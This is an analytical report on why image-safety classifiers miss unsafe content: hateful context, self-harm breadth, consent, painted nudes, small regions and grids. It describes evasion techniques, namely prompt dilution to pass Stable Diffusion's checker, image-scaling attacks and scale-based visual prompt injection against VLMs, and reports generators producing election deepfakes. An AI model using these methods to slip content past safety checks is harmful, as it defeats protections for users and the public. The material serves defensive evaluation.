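QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2 were built for safety checking, but they did no better on hate than a general model. Piao and colleagues compared seven general-purpose and safety models with their own, SafeGuard-VL, and none of the seven scored above 0.27 on hate. Blocking every image would have scored 0.278 if the test images had the same mix as the full dataset. SafeGuard-VL scored 0.506, which is still below what Q16, a small classifier from 2022, scored on this benchmark. These are all small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger ones that OpenAI or Google can run on their own services in late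 2026.

New research still uses the older classifiers. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which aims to make image generators safer, describes a training dataset whose safety labels came from NudeNet and Q16. An unsafe image that both classifiers miss enters such a dataset labelled as safe. To guard against this in their evaluation, the researchers also scored the generated images with LlavaGuard, a classifier that had not been used for the labelling. *Yuvion VL* (2026), which presents a content moderation model, still uses UnsafeBench as a test but reduces its categories to a single choice between safe and unsafe. This makes comparison with other benchmarks easier but hides which categories a model misses.

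### Violence and gore

UnsafeBench's violence category covers violent acts and the suffering of others, while gore mostly falls under "shocking". GPT-4V scored higher on shocking images than on violent ones, even when each score is compared with what a checker would get by blocking every image. This is probably because blood and open wounds are easier to see than a threat, since a man holding a knife may be an attacker or a cook.

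These distinctions don't matter for a checker without any violence label. *Not Just Text* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that words written on an input picture can influence the new picture a generator makes from it. The researchers added words such as "naked", "bloody" and "hat" to portrait photographs, had four generators restyle them, and ran Stable Diffusion's checker on the output. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator, the checker flagged 21.3% of the "naked" pictures but only 1.2% of the "bloody" ones, little more than the 0.7% it flagged of the "hat" pictures.

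These percentages aren't detection rates, because the researchers didn't confirm that each picture showed nudity or blood. The word "bloody" may just have had less effect on the generator. The researchers did measure how far each word shifted the pictures' CLIP similarity towards its own meaning. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, "naked" had the larger effect, which may explain some of the gap. But on FLUX, "bloody" raised the similarity score by 4.31 points and "naked" by only 1.69, yet the checker flagged 8.4% of the "naked" pictures and 2.9% of the "bloody" ones. A weak effect on the generator can't explain that result, but the missing category can, which is also Cheng and colleagues' explanation.

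To cover violence, a developer could add "blood" or "corpse" to the stored concepts in an afternoon. Choosing a threshold would take longer, because horror films, surgery and butchers' shops all involve blood, and most services want to allow images of at least some of these.

### Hate symbols, memes and context

Even a well-chosen label may not be enough to detect hateful images. The policy behind UnsafeBench prohibits hateful symbols, negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups to animals or objects. Even symbols, which look easiest to detect because their shapes are fixed, can mean different things in different settings. The swastika is sacred to Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and it also appears in histories of the Second World War. The Celtic cross, one of the researchers' search terms, has been adopted by white supremacists but is also common in Irish churchyards. A checker that blocks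 every Celtic cross will also block pictures of those churchyards, and a checker that tries to judge the setting will sometimes be wrong.

Stereotypes and comparisons are harder to recognise. A picture of a monkey is harmless, and so is a portrait of a footballer, but putting them side by side can be a racist insult. The insult depends on the relation between the two and on a history that the viewer has to know. A single embedding of the whole picture records fairly well that a monkey and a man are present, but it probably does not capture the insult.

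Memes pose the same problem when they combine pictures with words. A photograph and a caption can each be innocent but hateful together, so a checker has to read the text in the picture and work out what it implies about the people shown. Some memes need no caption because regular users of a forum already know what the drawing stands for, as with the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature that circulates widely on 4chan. Qu and colleagues found that both Q16 and GPT-4V passed examples of it, along with tattooed swastikas. They count 58 hateful images that both classifiers passed, but this seems inconsistent with their other figures, since a 14.4% miss rate on 160 images is only 23.

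In hateful optical illusions, the light and dark areas of an ordinary scene form a hateful symbol or word when seen from a distance. A checker may detect only the scene, even when it has a label for the hateful content.

UnsafeBench provides little evidence about AI-generated hateful images, because only 44 of its 160 hateful images came from an image generator. The rest are web images, which an output checker would never be given.

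Culture affects how people label images as well as what the images show. Piao and colleagues had people label the same images under five invented policies, from very permissive to very strict, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. The extremes are deliberately odd (the strictest policy forbids kissing), but real rules also differ. German law restricts the public display of Nazi symbols, for example, while US law generally doesn't. A classifier trained on one country's judgments will apply them everywhere unless the operator can give it different rules. One advantage of judges that read a written policy is that the operator can change the policy for each country.

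### Self-harm

Fewer classifiers cover self-harm than hate. Of the five specialised classifiers in UnsafeBench, only Q16 has a self-harm score, which is 0.483. Q16 has no dedicated label for self-harm, so the researchers inferred that it covers the category from its training pictures, which people had rated for morality. Those ratings are a strange basis for detecting self-harm, since many people would feel pity when they saw a picture of someone injuring themselves, and might well not call it immoral.

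GPT-4V and LLaVA reached 0.590 on this benchmark, and the best of the newer models, QwenGuard, reached 0.596, so there has been almost no progress. On a separate dataset of self-harm pictures, however, GPT-4V scored an F1 of 0.924. Qu and colleagues describe this dataset as 544 pictures of hanging and 50 of scars. Because it contains no safe images, a classifier can't raise a false alarm on it, so that F1 corresponds to a recall of about 86%.

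The category's breadth probably explains the difference. A hanging is easy to recognise, but UnsafeBench's definition also includes eating disorders, and its search terms ranged from self-burning to nail-biting and alcohol abuse. A very thin person may have anorexia, cancer or neither. A scarred arm might appear in a post that encourages cutting or in one about recovery, and many services would want to block the first and allow the second. The picture alone often doesn't show which case applies, but the user's prompt might, if the checker could read it.

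### Real people and consent

Many rules about pictures of real people depend on who the person is and whether they agreed to be shown, and neither fact is in the picture. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes a campaign advertisement in which Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, used AI to show himself operating a subway and washing windows at a great height. Many people would call the same pictures deepfakes if an opponent had made them without his consent, but an output checker would receive identical pixels in both cases.

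Identifying the person in an image is easier than finding out whether they consented to it. A service can compare faces with a database of politicians and film stars, although this will sometimes block images of lookalikes. It can't do the same for private individuals without a database of everyone's faces, which would itself be a serious threat to privacy. Even when a service knows who someone is, it has to establish consent some other way, for instance by having people verify their identity and register permission before anyone can use their likeness.

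A nudity checker gives some accidental protection against nude pictures of people who never agreed to them, because a service that blocks all nudity blocks these too. A service that allows adult content loses this protection and has to separate permitted pictures from abusive ones that look the same. A nudity checker also misses fully clothed pictures of someone taking a bribe or being arrested.

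One way round the difficulty is to prohibit a whole subject. Under the DALL·E policy that UnsafeBench uses, a politician or a ballot box could be enough to put a picture in the "political" category. A classifier can apply such a rule from the image alone, but the rule also blocks much legitimate work. Another way is to check the prompt, where the person's name often appears. According to Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, OpenAI announced in January 2024 that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Because that promise concerns requests, it requires no face recognition on the output.

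By October 2026, OpenAI's systems allowed much more. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested a broader range of election images, mostly of fake documents and invented people. In the first round, begun in February, every tool produced convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company.

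That company was OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now consistently answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas it had sometimes produced realistic pictures before. But Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. The remaining three generators changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

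These tests cover whole systems, so a fake that reaches the user has passed the prompt filter, the chat model and the output checker, if the service runs all three. They don't show which layer should have stopped it. OpenAI's improvement probably came from somewhere before the output checker, because a checker can't turn a photograph into a cartoon.

It's also unclear what an output checker should have looked for. A picture of someone posting ballots breaks no visible rule, and it may accurately illustrate how people vote by mail. It becomes disinformation when someone claims it records a real fraud. In one test, Runway's tool drew a requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then asked Gemini to put the ballots back, and it did, producing another picture of someone handling envelopes.

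Some services' rules may omit the category. During the tests, xAI's chatbot Grok produced the reply "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but if the reply is accurate, a checker that enforced xAI's policy perfectly would still have passed the fakes.

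## Why detectors trained on photographs miss paintings, drawings and abstract images

Checkers also miss content they were built to detect. A classifier trained on photographs to detect nudity may fail to flag a painting of the same body in the same pose. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used to check.

### What a detector learns from photographs

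A classifier trained on labelled photographs can learn to use any visual pattern that helps separate the nudes from the rest, because its training doesn't include a definition of nudity.

Early nudity detectors relied on a single cue, the proportion of skin-coloured pixels in an image, according to Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. The result varied with the lighting and the person's skin colour, and images of people in bikinis could set off the detector. Picasso's *Blue Nude* of 1902 shows an undressed woman, but hardly any of its pixels are skin-coloured.

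Neural networks replaced these programs and can use many cues at once. Nobody can simply read the cues off the weights, but they probably include fine skin texture, the gradual shading of a rounded body, and the body's outline and position in the frame. An oil painting usually keeps the outline and much of the shading but replaces skin texture with brushstrokes. A line drawing keeps little except the outline, and anime adds flat colour and unusual proportions. An abstract picture may break up even the outline, and people may then disagree about what it shows.

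Statisticians distinguish two changes that can cause detector errors. In covariate shift, the mix of images, p(x), changes, but the correct label y for any given image x, described by p(y | x), does not. Training minimises the average error over the old mix, so it does little to reduce errors on kinds of image that were rare in it. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same image needs a different label. A painted nude can involve both, because it looks unlike the training photographs and because the operator may consider it art.

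### Scores on web images and generated images

Qu and colleagues scored the classifiers in UnsafeBench separately on web images and on AI-generated ones, which came mostly from Stable Diffusion. These are the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
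| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, improved on them, while the three specialised nudity checkers got worse. F1 depends on the share of unsafe images, so a different share in the two groups could explain some of the changes, but probably not all of them. It would tend to move every classifier's score in the same direction, and these scores moved in opposite directions on the same images.

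Training data probably explains part of this, but the evidence is mixed. LLaVA gained even more than MultiHeaded without any special training on unsafe generated images. Q16, which learned from real images, fell from 0.641 to 0.336 on hateful content but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking content. In this study, "real-world" means not made by AI, so a real-world image isn't necessarily a photograph. Qu and colleagues describe NudeNet as trained only on real-world images, but their appendix lists drawings and hentai (pornographic anime) among the categories in its dataset.

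Stable Diffusion's checker needs a different explanation, because its developers used no labelled photographs at all. One possibility lies in the arithmetic of cosine similarity. CLIP embeddings record style as well as subject. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.22 to a stored concept, and that repainting it adds a style component half as long as the original embedding and at right angles to both the embedding and the concept. The similarity then falls to

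0.22 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.197

With a threshold of 0.20, the checker would block the photograph and pass the painting, although both show the same amount of nudity. These numbers are invented, but the checker's real margins are just as narrow.

Qu and colleagues clustered the three nudity checkers' errors on sexual content by CLIP embedding, then looked at the image nearest the centre of each cluster to see what the missed images had in common. Two of the four clusters of missed generated images showed nudity in an artistic style, whereas the checkers rarely missed realistic nudity in web images. They found artistic fight scenes when they did the same for Q16's and GPT-4V's errors on violence, so the problem isn't limited to nudity or to small classifiers.

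However, a central image may not represent its whole cluster. Besides differing in style, the generated images were noisier and more complex by the researchers' measurements, and many were grids of several pictures, which cause errors of their own.

### Repainting the same pictures

Qu and colleagues therefore tried changing the style while keeping the content the same. They randomly chose 40 realistic web images, 20 sexual and 20 violent, from those that the relevant classifiers had already classified correctly. These classifiers were NudeNet and LAION's detector for the sexual images and Q16 for the violent ones.

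The researchers used Stable Diffusion's image-editing function to redo each picture as an oil painting at six strengths, from slight to pronounced. They also arranged each picture in grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4, giving 240 painted versions and 120 grid versions in all. They checked these by hand and discarded those in which the editing had altered the content. This left 17 originals with nine variations each, or 153 variations in total (102 paintings and 51 grids).

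The share of correct answers generally fell as the painted style got stronger, and also as the grids got larger. Qu and colleagues conclude that artistic style makes classifiers trained on real-world images less effective.

The direction of the result is believable, but 17 pictures are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Each picture counts for 6 percentage points, and for more in any one classifier's score, because no classifier judged both the sexual and the violent pictures. Even if a classifier had judged all 17 and got 10 right (59%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 78%. The six painted versions of each picture add less information than six separate pictures would, because versions of the same picture are likely to succeed or fail together.

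The selection is a bigger problem. The detector had classified every original correctly, so the score began at 100% and could only go down. Almost any substantial edit would probably have lowered it. A useful control would have been to run the same pictures through the same editing function at the same strengths, but ask for a photograph. Without one, it's hard to separate the effect of the oil-painting style from the other marks that the generator leaves on a picture. The manual review also removed more than half of the originals, keeping only those whose content was intact after repainting. Oil painting is also only one style, and a fairly realistic one, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle anime or abstract art.

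### Nudes by human painters

Riccio and colleagues tested a much larger sample, though their aim was to study the censorship of art. They ran three detectors on 3,173 artworks tagged as nudes on WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The detectors were a version of NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

OpenNSFW2 flagged 94.7% of the pornography but only 35.8% of the artworks. NudeNet's detection rate fell further, from 95.8% to 8.0%. OpenNSFW2's rate on pornography is in line with that in *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that Yahoo's model caught 94.0% of 1,000 pornographic images from social media and the wider web.

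Style can't explain the whole gap, because subjects such as a bather drying her hair are less explicit than most pornography. Comparing artworks with each other better shows the effect of style. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, whose nudes are fairly naturalistic, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, who flattened and elongated his figures. OpenNSFW2 flagged about half of the female nudes made before 1800 and about a fifth of those made since 2000. These results fit the idea that detectors respond to lifelike bodies, although poses and subjects have also changed over the centuries.

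Composition may also matter. In a separate set of 143 contemporary works removed from social media, the works that all three detectors flagged tended to place the body nearer the centre, with fewer other objects and artistic elements around it, than the works that all three passed. The flagged works were no more explicit than the passed ones.

### Is a painted nude prohibited at all?

Riccio and colleagues classed every artwork as safe, so their study did not measure misses and counted a detector as correct when it passed a painted nude. Qu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such images are unsafe, but for UnsafeBench they judged each image by its content and intention, whatever its form. Passing an explicit painting can therefore count as a miss in UnsafeBench and as correct in Riccio and colleagues' study.

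The choice greatly affects the measured miss rate. The table applies two rules to Riccio and colleagues' results. The last column pools the artworks with the pornography, so its figures depend on the two sets being about the same size.

| Detector | Artworks flagged | Pornography flagged | Miss rate if art is allowed | Miss rate if all nudity is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0% | 95.8% | 4.2% | 49.0% |
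| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 35.4% |
| Private Detector | 7.4% | 72.2% | 27.8% | 60.9% |

Even the ranking changes. NudeNet misses least if art is allowed, and OpenNSFW2 misses least if it isn't.

The definition may also have affected UnsafeBench's comparison between web and generated images. If generated nudes are more often painterly, a checker that treats artistic nudes as safe will score worse on them than on web nudes under UnsafeBench's labels. Largely the same team produced UnsafeBench and MultiHeaded, so MultiHeaded's improvement may partly reflect a shared view of what counts as unsafe.

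Companies disagree about this as well. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the rules of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe. All five prohibited explicit nudity, but only OpenAI and Midjourney also mentioned nudity that isn't explicit. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Runway's rule against any depiction of adult nudity and Google's rule against explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification. Read literally, Runway's rule would cover a copy of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* and Google's wouldn't. But when Riccio, Curto and Oliver tried 161 prompts on five image generators, the generators' behaviour didn't always match the published guidelines.

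A rule that depends on purpose is as hard for an output checker to apply as one that depends on consent. Exempting anything that looks like a painting would be easy but unwise, because a generator can render any subject as an oil painting, including explicit sex. It makes more sense to set one limit on how explicit an image may be and apply it in every medium.

A detector trained to tell art from pornography can easily learn, by accident, to tell paintings from photographs instead. Riccio and colleagues gave their three detectors further training, with WikiArt nudes labelled safe and pornography labelled unsafe. Accuracy on new images from both sources rose above 95%. But all three labelled only about 60% of the contemporary works removed from social media as safe. Two-thirds of those works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and the detectors had probably learned to flag images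 that look like photographs.

### Anime, illustration and newer generators

VisionHarm-C, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built to test their own classifier, SafeVision, has a more detailed rule for drawn images. The rule treats paintings and sculptures of nudes as normal but prohibits sexually explicit cartoons and animation. Of the benchmark's 2,863 images, 2,213 are AI-generated, some by models such as FLUX.1 and Janus Pro, which are newer than those used for UnsafeBench.

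SafeVision put 91.3% of these generated images in the right category, GPT-4o 75.8% and LlavaGuard 54.5%. LlavaGuard did better on Xu and colleagues' other benchmark, which consists of web images, scoring 72.7%, but InternVL2.5, a general-purpose model, did worse there, scoring 53.4% against 75.1% on the generated images. The two benchmarks also use different categories, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to image style. The overall scores are even less informative about cartoons, because only 71 images carry the "adult cartoon" label, and a model that got every one of them wrong would lose about 2.5 percentage points.

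Other recent work mentions the problem but doesn't measure it separately. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three experts label each of 8,015 generated images for nudity, violence and horror, then compared the labels with the results from four automatic classifiers. The interpretation of abstract or artistic content was one source of disagreement, along with poor image quality and differences in tolerance. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was then nearly three years old. Bao and colleagues also list artistic styles and abstract representation as difficulties for moderation, but their pornography test used ordinary web images, on which four commercial services and Yahoo's model had F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.95.

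Newer detectors may have narrowed the gap. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses one from Freepik, a stock-image company, and describes it as the most accurate public detector of its kind, especially on generated images. Its developers trained it on 100,000 machine-labelled images. It sorts images into four levels, from neutral to high, so an operator could allow a mildly suggestive painting and still block an explicit one.

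## Small regions, downsampling and multi-panel images

A checker that reliably blocks an explicit photograph may pass the same photograph when it fills only a corner of a larger scene. Most checkers shrink a picture to a small fixed size before classifying it, and many then represent it as a single embedding. Shrinking removes detail from the explicit part, and the embedding mixes what remains of it with the rest of the picture.

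### What shrinking removes

ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion's checker, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide. That makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Suppose a generator produces a picture 1,024 pixels wide and high, with prohibited content in a region 128 pixels across. After shrinking, the region measures

128 × 224 / 1,024 = 28 pixels

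across, or two patches by two. Only 4 of the 256 patches then show the prohibited content. (If the region doesn't line up with the patches, it spreads over as many as nine, which also contain some of the surroundings.) The region started with 16,384 pixels and now has 784, so about 95% of them are gone. At 128 pixels a viewer can usually tell what a figure is doing. At 28, roughly the size of an icon, often only the pose and the main colours survive.

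Pictures that aren't square lose more. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard preprocessing for CLIP models, which shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. For a picture of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, this discards a sixth of the width on each side, so a third of the picture never reaches a checker that relies on this preprocessing. Padding the picture into a square would keep all of it, but the 128-pixel region would shrink to about 19 pixels instead of 28.

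*DetailCLIP* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured how object size affects CLIP's ability to find photographs by the name of an object. CLIP's recall for the top result was 8.63% on the full set of photographs, but 3.98% on those whose largest labelled object covered at most 1% of the area. Both figures are very low, partly because the dataset leaves many objects unlabelled and so counts some correct results as wrong, which makes the drop more informative than the figures themselves.

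### Why the embedding leaves things out

An object's position in the image also affects how well CLIP models recognise it. Chew and colleagues took photographs of a household object placed on, under or beside a table or chair, and had CLIP models choose between four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something else. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose correctly for 94.2% of the pictures with the object on the furniture, near the centre of the image, but for only 76.7% of those with the object under or beside it. This was the smallest gap among the 17 models they tested. An object under a table may be harder to make out, so they also pasted objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds. The models still did worse when the object was away from the centre.

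The encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector that becomes the embedding. Chew and colleagues found that the patch vectors still carried information about objects near the edge, but the summary vector drew mostly on the middle of the image. In one example, the embedding kept almost no information about a dog beside a table, though the dog was clearly visible in the photograph.

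CLIP's training probably explains this. *Swiss Army Knife* (2024), a paper on combining vision models, notes that the training matched only the summary vector to captions, which mostly describe the main subject. Small objects ended up with patch vectors much like those of the background. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives a similar explanation and reports that CLIP barely responds to a person in a picture dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus. Ignoring the person does little harm when matching photographs to captions, but a nudity checker usually needs to assess the person.

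### Prompt dilution

Rando and colleagues found that this weakness makes Stable Diffusion's checker easy to evade, even for someone who knows nothing about its stored concepts. In their method, called prompt dilution, the user adds details unrelated to nudity so that the generator draws a fuller scene in which the explicit part is only one element. The embedding of the whole picture then lies further from the embedding of a word such as "nudity". Explicit pictures from one diluted prompt passed the checker roughly half the time, but a single prompt does not show how often the method works in general.

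A toy example shows why. Suppose the prohibited part of a picture would have a similarity of 0.30 to a stored concept if it filled the frame, and the rest of the picture has no similarity to that concept at all. If the prohibited part contributes a share w of the embedding, the similarity is roughly

0.30 × w

With a threshold of 0.20, the checker blocks the picture only while w is above two thirds.

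This overstates the problem a little. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, and a mixture of two unrelated embeddings is shorter than either of them, so dividing by the length restores part of the loss. If the two parts are at right angles, the similarity becomes

0.30w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

which falls below 0.20 when w is under about 47%. Harmless scenery rarely scores exactly zero either. If it scored 0.10 on its own, the simple version of the sum would cross the threshold at a half. On any of these assumptions, prohibited content could make up more than 40% of the embedding and still pass. Nor is w the same as area, since a small figure in the centre may count for more than a large one at the edge.

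Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, derive the mixing rule from the requirement that the embedding of a picture of two objects be close to both objects and far from everything else. The best embedding is then the sum of the two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length 1. The proof assumes an idealised world of clearly distinct objects. Extended to k unrelated objects of equal weight, the rule divides the similarity to each by √k. A similarity of 0.30 falls to 0.21 with two objects and to 0.17 with three, and 0.17 is below every threshold in Stable Diffusion's checker.

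Real photographs follow the same trend. Kang and colleagues found that the average similarity between everyday photographs and the names of the objects in them fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were no more similar to the photographs than to images of random noise. Objects in crowded photographs also tend to be smaller, so the decline probably reflects both size and number.

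Dilution may weaken checkers trained on labelled pictures less than those that compare embeddings with fixed phrases. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings, using computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, still well above chance. The embedding therefore retains some information about individual objects, and a linear probe trained on crowded scenes might detect nudity that a comparison with the word "nude" misses.

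### Grids of small pictures

Generated images often come as grids, with several small pictures on one canvas. In Qu and colleagues' study, the generated sexual images that nudity checkers missed fell into four clusters. Two clusters were artistic, and the central image of each of the other two was a grid. Such grids usually held four or nine pictures, and they also appeared among the violent images that Q16 and GPT-4V misclassified.

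In the small experiment with altered pictures described earlier, NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally did worse as the grid grew from 2×2 to 3×3 to 4×4.

Two mechanisms could be involved, and the table shows both for a checker with a 224-pixel input. The last column applies the mixing rule to a grid where one panel is prohibited and the rest are unrelated, starting from a similarity of 0.30.

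| Layout | Width of each panel | Patches per panel | Similarity with one prohibited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture | 224 pixels | 256 | 0.30 |
| 2×2 | 112 pixels | 64 | 0.15 |
| 3×3 | about 75 pixels | about 28 | 0.10 |
| 4×4 | 56 pixels | 16 | 0.075 |

Qu and colleagues appear to have filled each grid with small copies of one unsafe picture. If so, dilution by harmless panels can't explain their result, and the checkers must have done worse because of the lost detail or the grid layout, which is probably rare in collections of ordinary photographs. Grids that mix one unsafe panel with harmless ones should be even harder to detect, but the experiment didn't include any.

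A service that assembles the grid itself can avoid the problem by checking each picture first. This doesn't help when the generator draws the panels in one picture, as in a comic page, because the checker has to find the panel borders before it can check each panel.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Attackers can also exploit the shrinking step itself. In an image-scaling attack, they alter a large picture so that it turns into a different one when software resizes it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack with a picture that looks like a sheep to a person, but that Baidu's image recognition service labelled a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. In a similar attack on a safety checker, a picture that looks prohibited to people would reach the classifier as something harmless.

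In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the weakness to the way many resizing methods ignore most of the picture. The simplest, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small version. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels square to 224 this way uses 50,176 of its 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. The small picture depends entirely on those pixels, even though a person looking at the large one mostly sees the other 95%. Bilinear scaling averages neighbouring pixels, but its basic form uses at most four for each new pixel, or 19% of the total here.

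Because the change happens before the classifier runs, retraining the classifier doesn't help. Even a perfect one would give the right answer about the wrong picture. Fortunately, the resizing step is simple enough to analyse completely, and the fixes are cheap:

- Area scaling gives every original pixel an equal say in the result, so an attacker would have to change the whole picture visibly.
- A reconstruction filter replaces the pixels that the resizing method is about to use with values estimated from their neighbours.
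- Anti-aliasing, which smooths the picture before sampling it, stopped the attack completely in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), at a performance cost of a couple of percent. Only some of the popular machine-learning tools were vulnerable by default.

These fixes make an attack fail but don't reveal that anyone tried. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) therefore compares ways of detecting altered pictures. One looks for the regular pattern that evenly spaced changes leave in the picture's frequencies, and another compares the suspect pixels with the clean ones around them. Both caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When only a small area changed, the frequency method caught 90% and the pixel comparison at least 75%. Attackers who knew about the defence defeated the frequency method, but the pixel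 comparison still worked. The paper recommends using both.

Users of hosted generators can't edit the finished image, so the attack matters mainly for uploaded pictures and for platforms where people post images made elsewhere.

A generator can produce pictures whose content depends on their size. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied generated images containing written instructions that current models could read only after the images were shrunk. The attack worked well only when the images were shrunk drastically, and at 224 pixels it succeeded about 7% of the time. General-purpose image filtering gave little protection. Their defence, ScaleGuard, compares what a model reads at several sizes and treats disagreement as a warning. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% against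 attackers who had adapted to it once.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the clean images in the test, which is encouraging but doesn't show that its false-alarm rate is zero. If 300 clean images produce no false alarms, for example, the true rate could still be about 1%, or tens of millions of false alarms for a service that makes billions of pictures. A safety checker could use the same idea by scoring each picture at two or three sizes, but ScaleGuard was tested on hidden text, and the results may not carry over to prohibited imagery.

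### Higher resolution

None of the defences against scaling attacks restores lost detail. Area scaling uses every pixel in a region 128 pixels wide, but it still shrinks that region to a width of 28 pixels.

A larger input gives the encoder more detail to work with but does not reduce dilution. An encoder with 14-pixel patches that accepts pictures 336 pixels wide has 576 patches, so the region would cover 9 of them instead of 4, but it would still make up only 1.6% of the picture. The larger input also requires more computation, because an encoder of this kind compares every patch with every other, and 2.25 times as many patches means about five times as many comparisons.

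Higher input resolution has had mixed results. In Chew and colleagues' test, moving to 336 pixels raised one model's accuracy on off-centre objects from 57.8% to 67.1% but lowered another's from 35.1% to 33.5%. Operators also cannot simply feed larger images to an existing checker. According to *QLIP* (2025), developers train CLIP encoders at one fixed image size, and changing that size by only a few pixels makes recognition substantially worse.

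### Tiling and its false alarms

Tiling addresses both the loss of detail and the dilution. The operator cuts the picture into smaller squares, runs the checker on each one and blocks the whole picture if the checker flags any square. In a tile 256 pixels wide, the 128-pixel region fills a quarter of the area and, after resizing, covers 64 patches instead of 4.

Tiling helps much less when a region falls where four tiles meet, because each tile contains only a quarter of it. Overlapping the tiles solves this. If each tile starts 128 pixels after the last, at least one contains the whole region wherever it lies, but the number of tiles rises from 16 to 49. Regions of other sizes need tiles of other sizes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the number of possible rectangular crops grows with the fourth power of the picture's width, and they propose a scheme in which the number grows only with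 the square. By their formula, a picture whose smallest crops are a tenth of its width still needs up to about 165 crops.

Each of these crops is another chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags a share f of harmless crops, and its mistakes on different crops are unrelated, the chance that it blocks a harmless picture after n crops is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 1% per crop and includes a check of the whole picture in every row.

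| Method | Crops checked | Region's share of the best crop | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture only | 1 | 1.6% | 1% |
| 16 separate tiles | 17 | 6% to 25% | 16% |
| 49 overlapping tiles | 50 | 25% | 39% |

No service could block 39% of harmless pictures. The true figure would be lower, because overlapping tiles often contain the same misleading object, which makes their errors partly related. But crops may confuse a checker more often than whole pictures do. For example, a close-up of a bent elbow, with no sleeve or face in view, can look like something else.

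With 50 unrelated crops, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% on each, or one in 5,000, to bring the overall rate back to 1%. To achieve that, it would have to require a much higher score before blocking, and would then miss some of the prohibited content that tiling was supposed to catch. Whether tiling is worthwhile depends on how much a prohibited region's score rises when it fills more of the frame, which an operator would have to measure on its own images.

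### Checking only the regions that matter

Checking fewer crops produces fewer false alarms, so it helps to choose them well. Rando and colleagues suggested dividing a generated picture into its components and checking each one. With a detector that finds people, a street scene with five pedestrians needs six checks, counting the whole picture, and the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 6%. NudeNet's detector looks for exposed body regions directly. But a region that a detector misses never gets its own check, and a detector needs an input larger than 224 pixels to find small figures.

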